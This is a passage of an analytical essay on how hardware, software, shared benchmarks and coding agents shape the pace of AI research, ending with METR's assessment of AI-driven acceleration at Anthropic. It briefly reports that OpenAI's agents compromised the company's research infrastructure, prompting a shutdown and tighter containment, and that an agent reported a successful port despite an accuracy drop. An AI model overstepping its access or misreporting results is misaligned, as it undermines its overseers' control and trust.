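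Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard training procedure, by the 1960s and applied it to image networks in 1989, but deep networks did not win wide acceptance until decades after their main parts existed. Ordinary processors were poor at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Many of the special AI computers of the 1980s suited logic programs instead, as did LISP and Prolog, the field's favourite programming languages. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, solved the hardware problem. Hooker contrasts a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

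Attention is a smaller example. Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximate versions that needed far less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these were no faster in practice, largely because they did not reduce memory traffic, and that few people adopted them. Some of them might have succeeded on chips with faster memory.

It is much harder to show that a better idea has lost permanently. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This shows that the idea was hard to explore, but not that it would have beaten the alternatives. Hooker accepts that nobody can easily tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. Neural networks are convincing evidence that hardware can hold back a better idea only because they eventually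 won. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a possible rival to today's transformers, but nobody yet knows whether it is the better idea.

The word "lottery" also makes the process sound more random than it is. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that researchers can influence hardware design, partly by writing programs for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available. But when Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers had good reason to serve established uses first.

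Software can have a similar effect. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning, an older approach to AI. They found no answer in most of their web searches about Fast Downward, while a PyTorch user can usually solve a problem with one search. They suspect that PyTorch's convenience draws people to deep learning, but acknowledge that deep learning's technical merits are hard to separate from its better tools.

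The hardware lottery limits efficiency measures, because comparing two methods by time or cost partly measures how well each one suits today's chips.

### Moving code to another chip

The hardware lottery would matter less if researchers could easily move their code between chips. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested this for PyTorch and two Google frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. For each framework, they took the 20 most-used functions and a random sample of the rest, a little over 60 in total. They ran the framework's own tests of those functions on a GPU and a TPU. The table shows the share of functions that failed at least some of their tests.

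| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were not much more reliable than rare ones. Speed varied even more. On the TPU, 81% of the PyTorch functions were more than ten times slower, while 92% of the functions in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, were faster. These gaps probably overstate the difference in ordinary training, because the tests are very short and fixed delays, such as compiling the code, take up much of the running time.

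Later tests measure different things, so they don't give a trend, but they suggest that outright failure has become less common. Google has worked with Meta on TorchTPU, a new way to run PyTorch on TPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that among the most popular models tested, 98% ran without crashing. That is Google's own figure, and a model can run without crashing and still produce wrong results. In a separate accuracy check, a language model passes if its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, is within 10% of the expected value, but many published improvements are smaller than 10%.

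AI agents can now write some of the missing kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes a system that produced working versions of 481 PyTorch operations for Meta's own chip, but did not try to make them fast. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent got 83–96% of 110 operations right on six kinds of hardware. But its code ran at 0.86 times the speed of the reference code on Nvidia's chips and 0.18 times on one of the others.

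In the most realistic test, *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) had an agent move ten whole PyTorch research projects to TPUs. Eight either supported the original paper's main claim or matched what the original code did on a GPU. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. The sample favoured small projects that looked feasible, so results might be worse on harder ones.

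In a follow-up experiment, the agent spread one project over four TPU chips and reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. The likely cause was a change in gradient clipping, which shrinks any training adjustment that exceeds a limit. The original code averaged the adjustments before clipping, while the new version clipped each chip's adjustment before averaging. If the limit is 1 and two chips compute adjustments of 3 and −1, averaging first gives 1, which is within the limit. Clipping first turns them into 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model learns nothing from that step.

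The project's method, LoRA+, was supposed to beat an older one that scores 85.6%. On a single TPU chip, it scored 86.54%, but a researcher who saw only the four-chip result might have concluded that it was worse than the older method.

### Shared data, code and challenges

The statistician David Donoho gives infrastructure a larger role than the other accounts do. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that AI research advances quickly because researchers share data and rerunnable code, and compete on public challenges with a fixed score. When all three are available almost instantly, someone can repeat a new experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and post a better result. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility and thinks all three parts are necessary.

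| What researchers have | What they lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data and a challenge | Other people's code | Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting film ratings |
| Code and a challenge | A common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

Research in other fields can be hard to reproduce even when its code is shared. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication project in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and researchers could reproduce only 31% of the analyses.

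Donoho goes further and suggests that deep learning itself was replaceable. He thinks that if AlexNet had not won in 2012, researchers with the same tools and funding could have improved some other method instead. This fits Hooker's view that early luck can decide which idea attracts investment, but nobody can test Donoho's claim.

The mechanism is plausible, but Donoho supports it with examples and his own long experience, not measurements. He estimates that the world's total computing power also grew perhaps 10,000-fold over the same years. Protein structure prediction had used challenges for decades before its scores jumped with the arrival of machine learning. That is consistent with his claim that challenges alone are not enough, but also with the simpler explanation that deep learning was a better method.

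Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, yet their models have continued to improve quickly, which counts against a strong version of the argument. These companies may have recreated the same conditions internally, where colleagues can share data, code and tests without publishing them. If so, Donoho could be right about why progress has been fast, but outsiders would no longer benefit from the sharing.

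His argument also explains rising scores better than it explains growing knowledge. Competition on a single number encourages people to find whatever raises it. Shared code made it easier to run the later retests that exposed inflated claims, but it did not prevent those claims.

### The closure of Papers with Code

In July 2025, Meta shut down Papers with Code, one of the services that best fitted Donoho's description. The free website linked research papers to their code and datasets, and listed the best score on each benchmark. It had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to one of its creators, cited by Coursera. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026). CodeSOTA offers a competing service and so has an interest in stressing the loss, but Coursera also reports the closure and says the old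 data remain public.

The site's closure made progress harder to track but did not necessarily slow it. Researchers lost a shared, regularly updated record of which methods had achieved which scores, but no model became less capable, and papers and code were still available elsewhere.

Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers and compile the leaderboards, and he checks the results. The agents could cover far more papers than volunteers, but they would have to detect when two papers tested their models under different conditions.

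The closure has already left a gap in the evidence about infrastructure. The estimate that 62% of public research code used PyTorch came from Papers with Code, and nobody can update it from the same source.

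## How much progress depends on infrastructure

AI models kept improving after Papers with Code closed, but that doesn't mean the site had contributed nothing. When people ask how much AI research depends on a tool, they can mean at least three things:

- Could researchers have got the same result without it?
- How much more would they achieve with a slightly better version?
- How much would they lose if it suddenly stopped working?

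Losing a piece of infrastructure can affect progress far more than improving it would. Nobody could train a language model without electricity, but a slightly steadier supply adds almost nothing. For a kernel that makes training 10% faster, the loss would be about as large as the original gain, because researchers could still get the same model by waiting a little longer.

People who argue about PyTorch often answer different questions. Some infer that a lack of tools delayed today's language models, because researchers have much better tools now than they had in 2018. Others reply that PyTorch 1.0 came out in October 2018 and JAX in December, and that OpenAI seems to have built its first GPT model with TensorFlow. This shows that PyTorch was not necessary for that model, but not that better tools added nothing later. PyTorch 2.0, for example, came out in 2023 with a compiler that makes some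 code run up to twice as fast.

Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, raises the same issue. Engineers developed tools like it for cloud computing before large language models existed. AI researchers probably did not need Docker, because they could have set up every machine by hand. That would have slowed their work, though nobody knows by how much.

Progress also depends less on any one tool than on a whole layer of infrastructure. If PyTorch disappeared, researchers could rewrite their code for JAX, though this would take a lot of work. Losing every framework would be much worse. If AI research moved to a very different approach, Docker would still be useful because it can run almost any software, but much of PyTorch might not be.

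### A tool that makes coding ten times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, and a new tool makes coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 4 days and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days. The counterfactual speed-up, the time needed without the tool divided by the time needed with it, is 100/64, or 1.56. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*),

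where *s* is the share of the original time that the tool affects and *k* is how many times faster it makes that part.

Coding now takes only 6% of the project's time, so further improvements to the coding tool would save little. Doubling its speed again would save two days, and even instant coding would save only four. But without the tool, the project would take 100 days again, 56% longer than it does now.

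The loss can also be larger than the original gain. If the researchers are out of practice and need twice as long to code by hand, the project will take 140 days, more than double the 64. They would lose less if they had time to relearn or find a replacement.

This calculation assumes that people do the same work with and without the tool. But they often change what they do, so METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data.

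Suppose she spends seven hours on work that AI doesn't speed up and one hour on a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Doing all of that without AI would take 27 hours, so her speed-up for the day is about 3.4 times. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and spent the extra hour on her other work. If the dashboard is worth as much to her as two hours of that work, AI has raised the value of her day by only 12.5%, from eight hours' worth to nine.

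### Can labour replace computing?

The 100-day project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, but in real research people can sometimes use more of one input to make up for less of another. For example, researchers who spend longer designing an experiment may need less computing power to run it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. For labour and computing, which both start at 1, the equal-weights formula used earlier for AI and human effort in programming becomes

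output = (½ × computing^*r* + ½ × labour^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of computing and labour. The table shows output as labour changes and computing stays at 1.

| Elasticity σ | 10% more labour | 10 times the labour | Unlimited labour | A tenth of the labour | No labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
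| 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | No limit | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 4.3 | No limit | 0.43 | 0.25 |

A 10% increase in labour raises output by about 5% whatever the elasticity, σ. An experiment that gave researchers slightly more help would therefore be almost useless for predicting how much they could do with ten times as much help, or how much less they could do with none. Those predictions depend on σ, which has to be estimated from large changes.

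*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, which measures how easily companies can replace labour with computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace labour with computing, the more its computing per employee should rise in response. The paper's estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per employee.

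They then tried a second version that counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations. Larger models may need larger experiments, so cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make research cheaper. If the price of computing falls tenfold while the leading models become 100 times larger, an experiment at their scale costs ten times more. In this version they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

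Which version is right depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict results at full scale, a company can run 1,000 times as many tests with the same computing power. This benefit doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's estimate if it stays constant, but it would matter if AI increased it by making researchers better at predicting from small tests. Small tests can be unreliable, though. In the optimiser retests described earlier, the newer methods lost most of their advantage on larger models.

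The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest assumption is that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

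Their reason for estimating σ was to find out whether AI could improve at an ever faster rate without more chips. In their model,

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × *A*^φ × (research effort)^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of today's algorithms, θ is a constant, φ describes whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Runaway growth is then possible only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers could set it off without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway growth is possible when φ + λ is above 1, which is much easier to meet.

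*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) sets σ to 1 instead of estimating it. It gives computing a weight of 0.20 and labour 0.80, based on the share of output that American research organisations pay to their staff. Ten times the computing then multiplies research output by 1.58, while ten times the researchers multiplies it by 6.3. The formula also explains why papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing doubled about every two.

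Douglas and Verstyuk's estimate fits growth in capability less well than growth in the number of papers. They combined thousands of benchmark results into an index that doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers did. They suggest that AI's share of the world's computing has grown, which their estimate did not allow for. The weight of 0.20 is also probably too low for the leading AI companies, which now spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

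*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* assumes that σ is below 1 between the tasks that make up AI research, so that the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. It notes that the computing used for experiments could also be a bottleneck, but leaves this to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* names two more possible bottlenecks, data and the computing needed to run AI researchers. The evidence doesn't yet rule out values of σ on either side of 1, so a forecast that depends on σ should give results for both.

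### When a tool arrives or disappears

Sudden changes in the available tools also provide evidence, without requiring anyone to choose a formula. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied one such change in computer science and electrical engineering. In 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for video games, and hobbyists soon got it working with ordinary computers. Researchers could then track movement without building their own equipment. Furman and Teodoridis found that the researchers produced more work and moved into topics further from their earlier ones. The effects were stronger among those who had not worked on motion sensing before.

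The Kinect study's subject is close to AI research, and the study shows that a cheap tool can change which projects people attempt and who attempts them, a benefit that the 100-day project leaves out. But it measures publications, which are a poor guide to knowledge, and it concerns a tool that automated one narrow task. It also gives little evidence about the effects of losing a tool, because the Kinect's arrival doesn't show what researchers would have done if it had later vanished.

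Programmers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries before and after the ban, using data on more than 8,000 GitHub users. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

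That result was weaker than it sounds. The normal chance of a release was only 2.4% a day, and the drop was the only statistically significant change among eight comparisons for those two days. If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant change would still be about one in three.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the first version, reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users and measured a wider range of work. The ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose.

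One explanation is that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down, because a beginner who trusts a wrong answer may lose more time than the tool saves. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Neither version is good evidence about what AI researchers would lose today. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it, and programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, or get around the ban with a virtual private network. Losing one early product for a few days under those conditions is very different from losing every coding agent in late 2026.

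### METR's developer experiments

A randomised experiment can measure a tool's effect more directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools for each task.

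The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. However, it used tools from the first half of 2025, and the developers already knew their projects very well, so they needed less help finding their way around the code.

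METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Same developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

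The estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speed-up of 1.2, but both of the new intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust either new estimate, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

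An experiment can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

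The study had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low and that AI did speed developers up by early 2026, but says its data are very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

The developers' reluctance is evidence that AI helps them, because people who turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool must expect to be worse off without it. But they may have been wrong, since the first group also thought that AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

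Even an accurate estimate for open-source developers would need adjusting for AI research. If coding is 40% of a researcher's work and AI cuts coding time by 18%, it cuts her total time by about 7%. But much AI research involves short experimental programs that don't need long-term maintenance, and AI may save more time on these than on mature projects with strict standards.

### When a training run breaks

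Hardware and the software that manages it fail often enough to show what researchers would lose without them. Few companies publish figures, but Meta gave detailed ones in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, so engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and useful training took up more than 90% of the time.

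Meta could keep training because it regularly saved checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can restart. If interruptions came at random at the rate Meta reported, a job that needed one full day of computing would take about 300 days on average without checkpoints, because each interruption would force it to start over. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, each interruption would lose about five minutes of work on average, or roughly 40 minutes a day in total, plus restart time.

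Training at this scale therefore requires checkpoints. But saving every five minutes instead of every ten would recover only about 20 minutes a day, and the extra saves take time too. Smaller jobs depend less on checkpoints. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of chips, a job on 16 GPUs would be interrupted about once every four months, and a researcher could reasonably risk not saving at all.

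Failure rates differ between clusters, and those on newer chips may differ from Meta's. Meta's figures also describe one long training run. A researcher may lose an afternoon to a failure in a small experiment, and a failure that produces no error message can lead her to the wrong conclusion.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. (Containers are the isolated software packages that Docker popularised.) It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their working methods. OpenAI also deliberately paused some of this training for two weeks, so the fall can't be attributed to the loss of the service alone.

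On 7 August, OpenAI required its researchers to run Astra, then its newest model, only in more secure environments. They adapted by shifting work to other models. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, and these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

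Measured by chips in use, the restriction would therefore have had almost no effect. But the researchers had presumably put Astra first because they thought that work was more valuable, so the restriction would also have reduced what they learned. OpenAI hasn't estimated that loss.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for their agents

Coding agents are the newest layer of research infrastructure, and OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a leading company uses them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which covers the company's November report, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. About two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times. Use is uneven. A researcher at the 90th percentile used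 $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $11,000 in September and almost ten times the median.

These figures measure input, and much of the work may be of little use. Success rates are more informative, and they depend heavily on the type of task. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with details from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may overlap with others.

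| Type of work | Estimated share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Agents are much better at watching an experiment than at starting one, and they fail at more than half of the tasks that involve building infrastructure. As in the 100-day project, the work they can't speed up will take a growing share of researchers' time. OpenAI also expects this and says computing may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

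The time saved also depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. She spends half an hour delegating it to an agent and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. With a 23% success rate, she saves about 11 minutes on average. With a 46% success rate, she saves about 53 minutes, almost five times as much. This assumes she always notices a failure. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

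OpenAI reported a rise from 23% to 46% for tasks of this length, but it can't attribute the whole increase to better agents. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would still save them time but would not be capability progress.

Researchers could apparently have come up with most of their main ideas without agents. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, although models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Codex may have been necessary for that idea to succeed when it did, but someone else might have suggested the same change later.

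OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

These trade-offs imply a more moderate effect on output than their size suggests. In the equal-weights formula, losing 30% of computing lowers output by 16% if σ is 2 and by 18% if σ is 0.5. Losing 40% of labour lowers it by 21% and 25% respectively. If the researchers thought these trades were only just worth making, agents were multiplying their teams' output by about 1.2 to 1.3. That is a large gain for one tool, but far smaller than one might expect from the 11-fold rise in agents' working time.

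This calculation is rough because it assumes equal weights and the researchers were answering a hypothetical question about a product their own company sells. METR's first experiment showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. The researchers' answers also concern a sudden loss of agents over three months, so they include the disruption of going back to old habits. They don't measure how much slower OpenAI would have been if it had never had agents and had organised its work without them.

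That difference may be growing. OpenAI's September report says that several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, and that attendance fell during 2026 as people asked agents instead. One team has stopped holding them. If the agents stopped working, its researchers would have neither kind of help until the team restarted the sessions.

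## Claims that progress has sped up

If coding agents multiply what research teams can do, AI may already be speeding up its own development. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Measuring such a speed-up requires choosing a scale on which the sizes of gains are meaningful, a baseline period and a set of models. Depending on these choices, the same year can show a threefold speed-up or none. Crediting AI with the increase also requires knowing how fast progress would have been without it.

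### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written "twice as fast" into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. It has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", with two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
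- The cause is plausibly AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

The first condition compares gains rather than scores, so it needs only an interval scale. Anthropic's index provides such a scale only if its assumptions about the shape of the curve are right. The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, whereas the threshold refers to overall capabilities.

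Using the "fastest sustained rate" as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach than using the average would. If progress is now 1.9 times the earlier average, but the company once sustained a pace 20% above that average, the relevant ratio is 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. The words "before AI contributed much" can make the threshold easier to reach. If researchers already got substantial help from AI during the baseline period, the true pre-AI rate was lower and the speed-up larger.

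The words "expects" and "plausibly" also make the threshold easier to reach. "Expects" means that Anthropic can cross it before the measured rate has doubled, and "plausibly" requires much less evidence than "probably". Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it is already close to expecting a doubling.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its August Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. This comparison differs from the one in the policy. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 18, which is 1.8 times the old rate. If the remaining problems are harder and it would gain only 8 points without AI, then AI has made progress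 2.25 times as fast. If it has hired many people and would gain 12 points without AI, the figure is 1.5.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the Utah news outlet KSL, METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall.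 No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was firmer than the evidence allowed.

### What METR found

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, the efficiency of training methods, computing, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for them.

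The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is the same problem as with the logistic curve, and more precise testing of the same models would not solve it.

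METR therefore also gave an overall judgement that drew on its other evidence. Most of the team thought that progress on well-specified tasks was probably running at about double Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes the team's conclusion somewhat more credible.

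Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave why its figure might be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving unusually fast, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could instead be too low if automating more research tasks is speeding up progress further.

News reports often shortened the baseline to "a year ago", which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A year before METR's report was November 2025, just after the start of METR's faster period. A reader who took the phrase literally would think the pace had doubled since then, but METR estimates that progress was already at the higher pace for most of that year.

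### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the factor would be about 1.3. This assumes that the other improvements would have happened without AI.

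METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster period began. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and outsiders can't easily judge. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Cotra adds that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

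The public evidence for an acceleration is therefore much better than the evidence for its cause. Readers can see how the index estimate depends on its assumptions, but they have to trust METR for the 80% figure. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in his statement on the report, said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against the threshold. That analysis would be most useful if it explained how Anthropic estimates what its researchers would have achieved without AI.

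### Twelve times faster at work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, by clicking on emoji, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

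METR had made a similar criticism in a May review (METR, 2026), which found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers.

"Twelve times as productive" is also ambiguous. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Experiments that people would otherwise have skipped, like the dashboard in the earlier example, are usually worth less than the time they would have taken.

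Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a more precise meaning. With a fourfold gain, Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without getting tired. The extra time would cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Few of the people who answered by clicking on an emoji are likely to have had this comparison in mind.

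Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in a July note listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That lower bound of two times is compatible with the staff's estimate but far below it.

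Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a large gain in productivity is what we should expect if overall progress has doubled. Her argument treats capability as the product of better methods and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. Let *a* be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. For overall progress to go *s* times as fast, methods have to improve

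1 + (*s* − 1)/*a*

times as fast. If *a* is one half and *s* is 2, that is three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and the computing used for experiments are about equally important to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The improvement in methods then grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold increase requires nine times the labour. The table applies the same steps to METR's whole range.

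| Overall progress | Methods improve | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

Cotra uses two to three for methods, which gives four to nine for labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and notes that the result is surprisingly close to the staff's 12.

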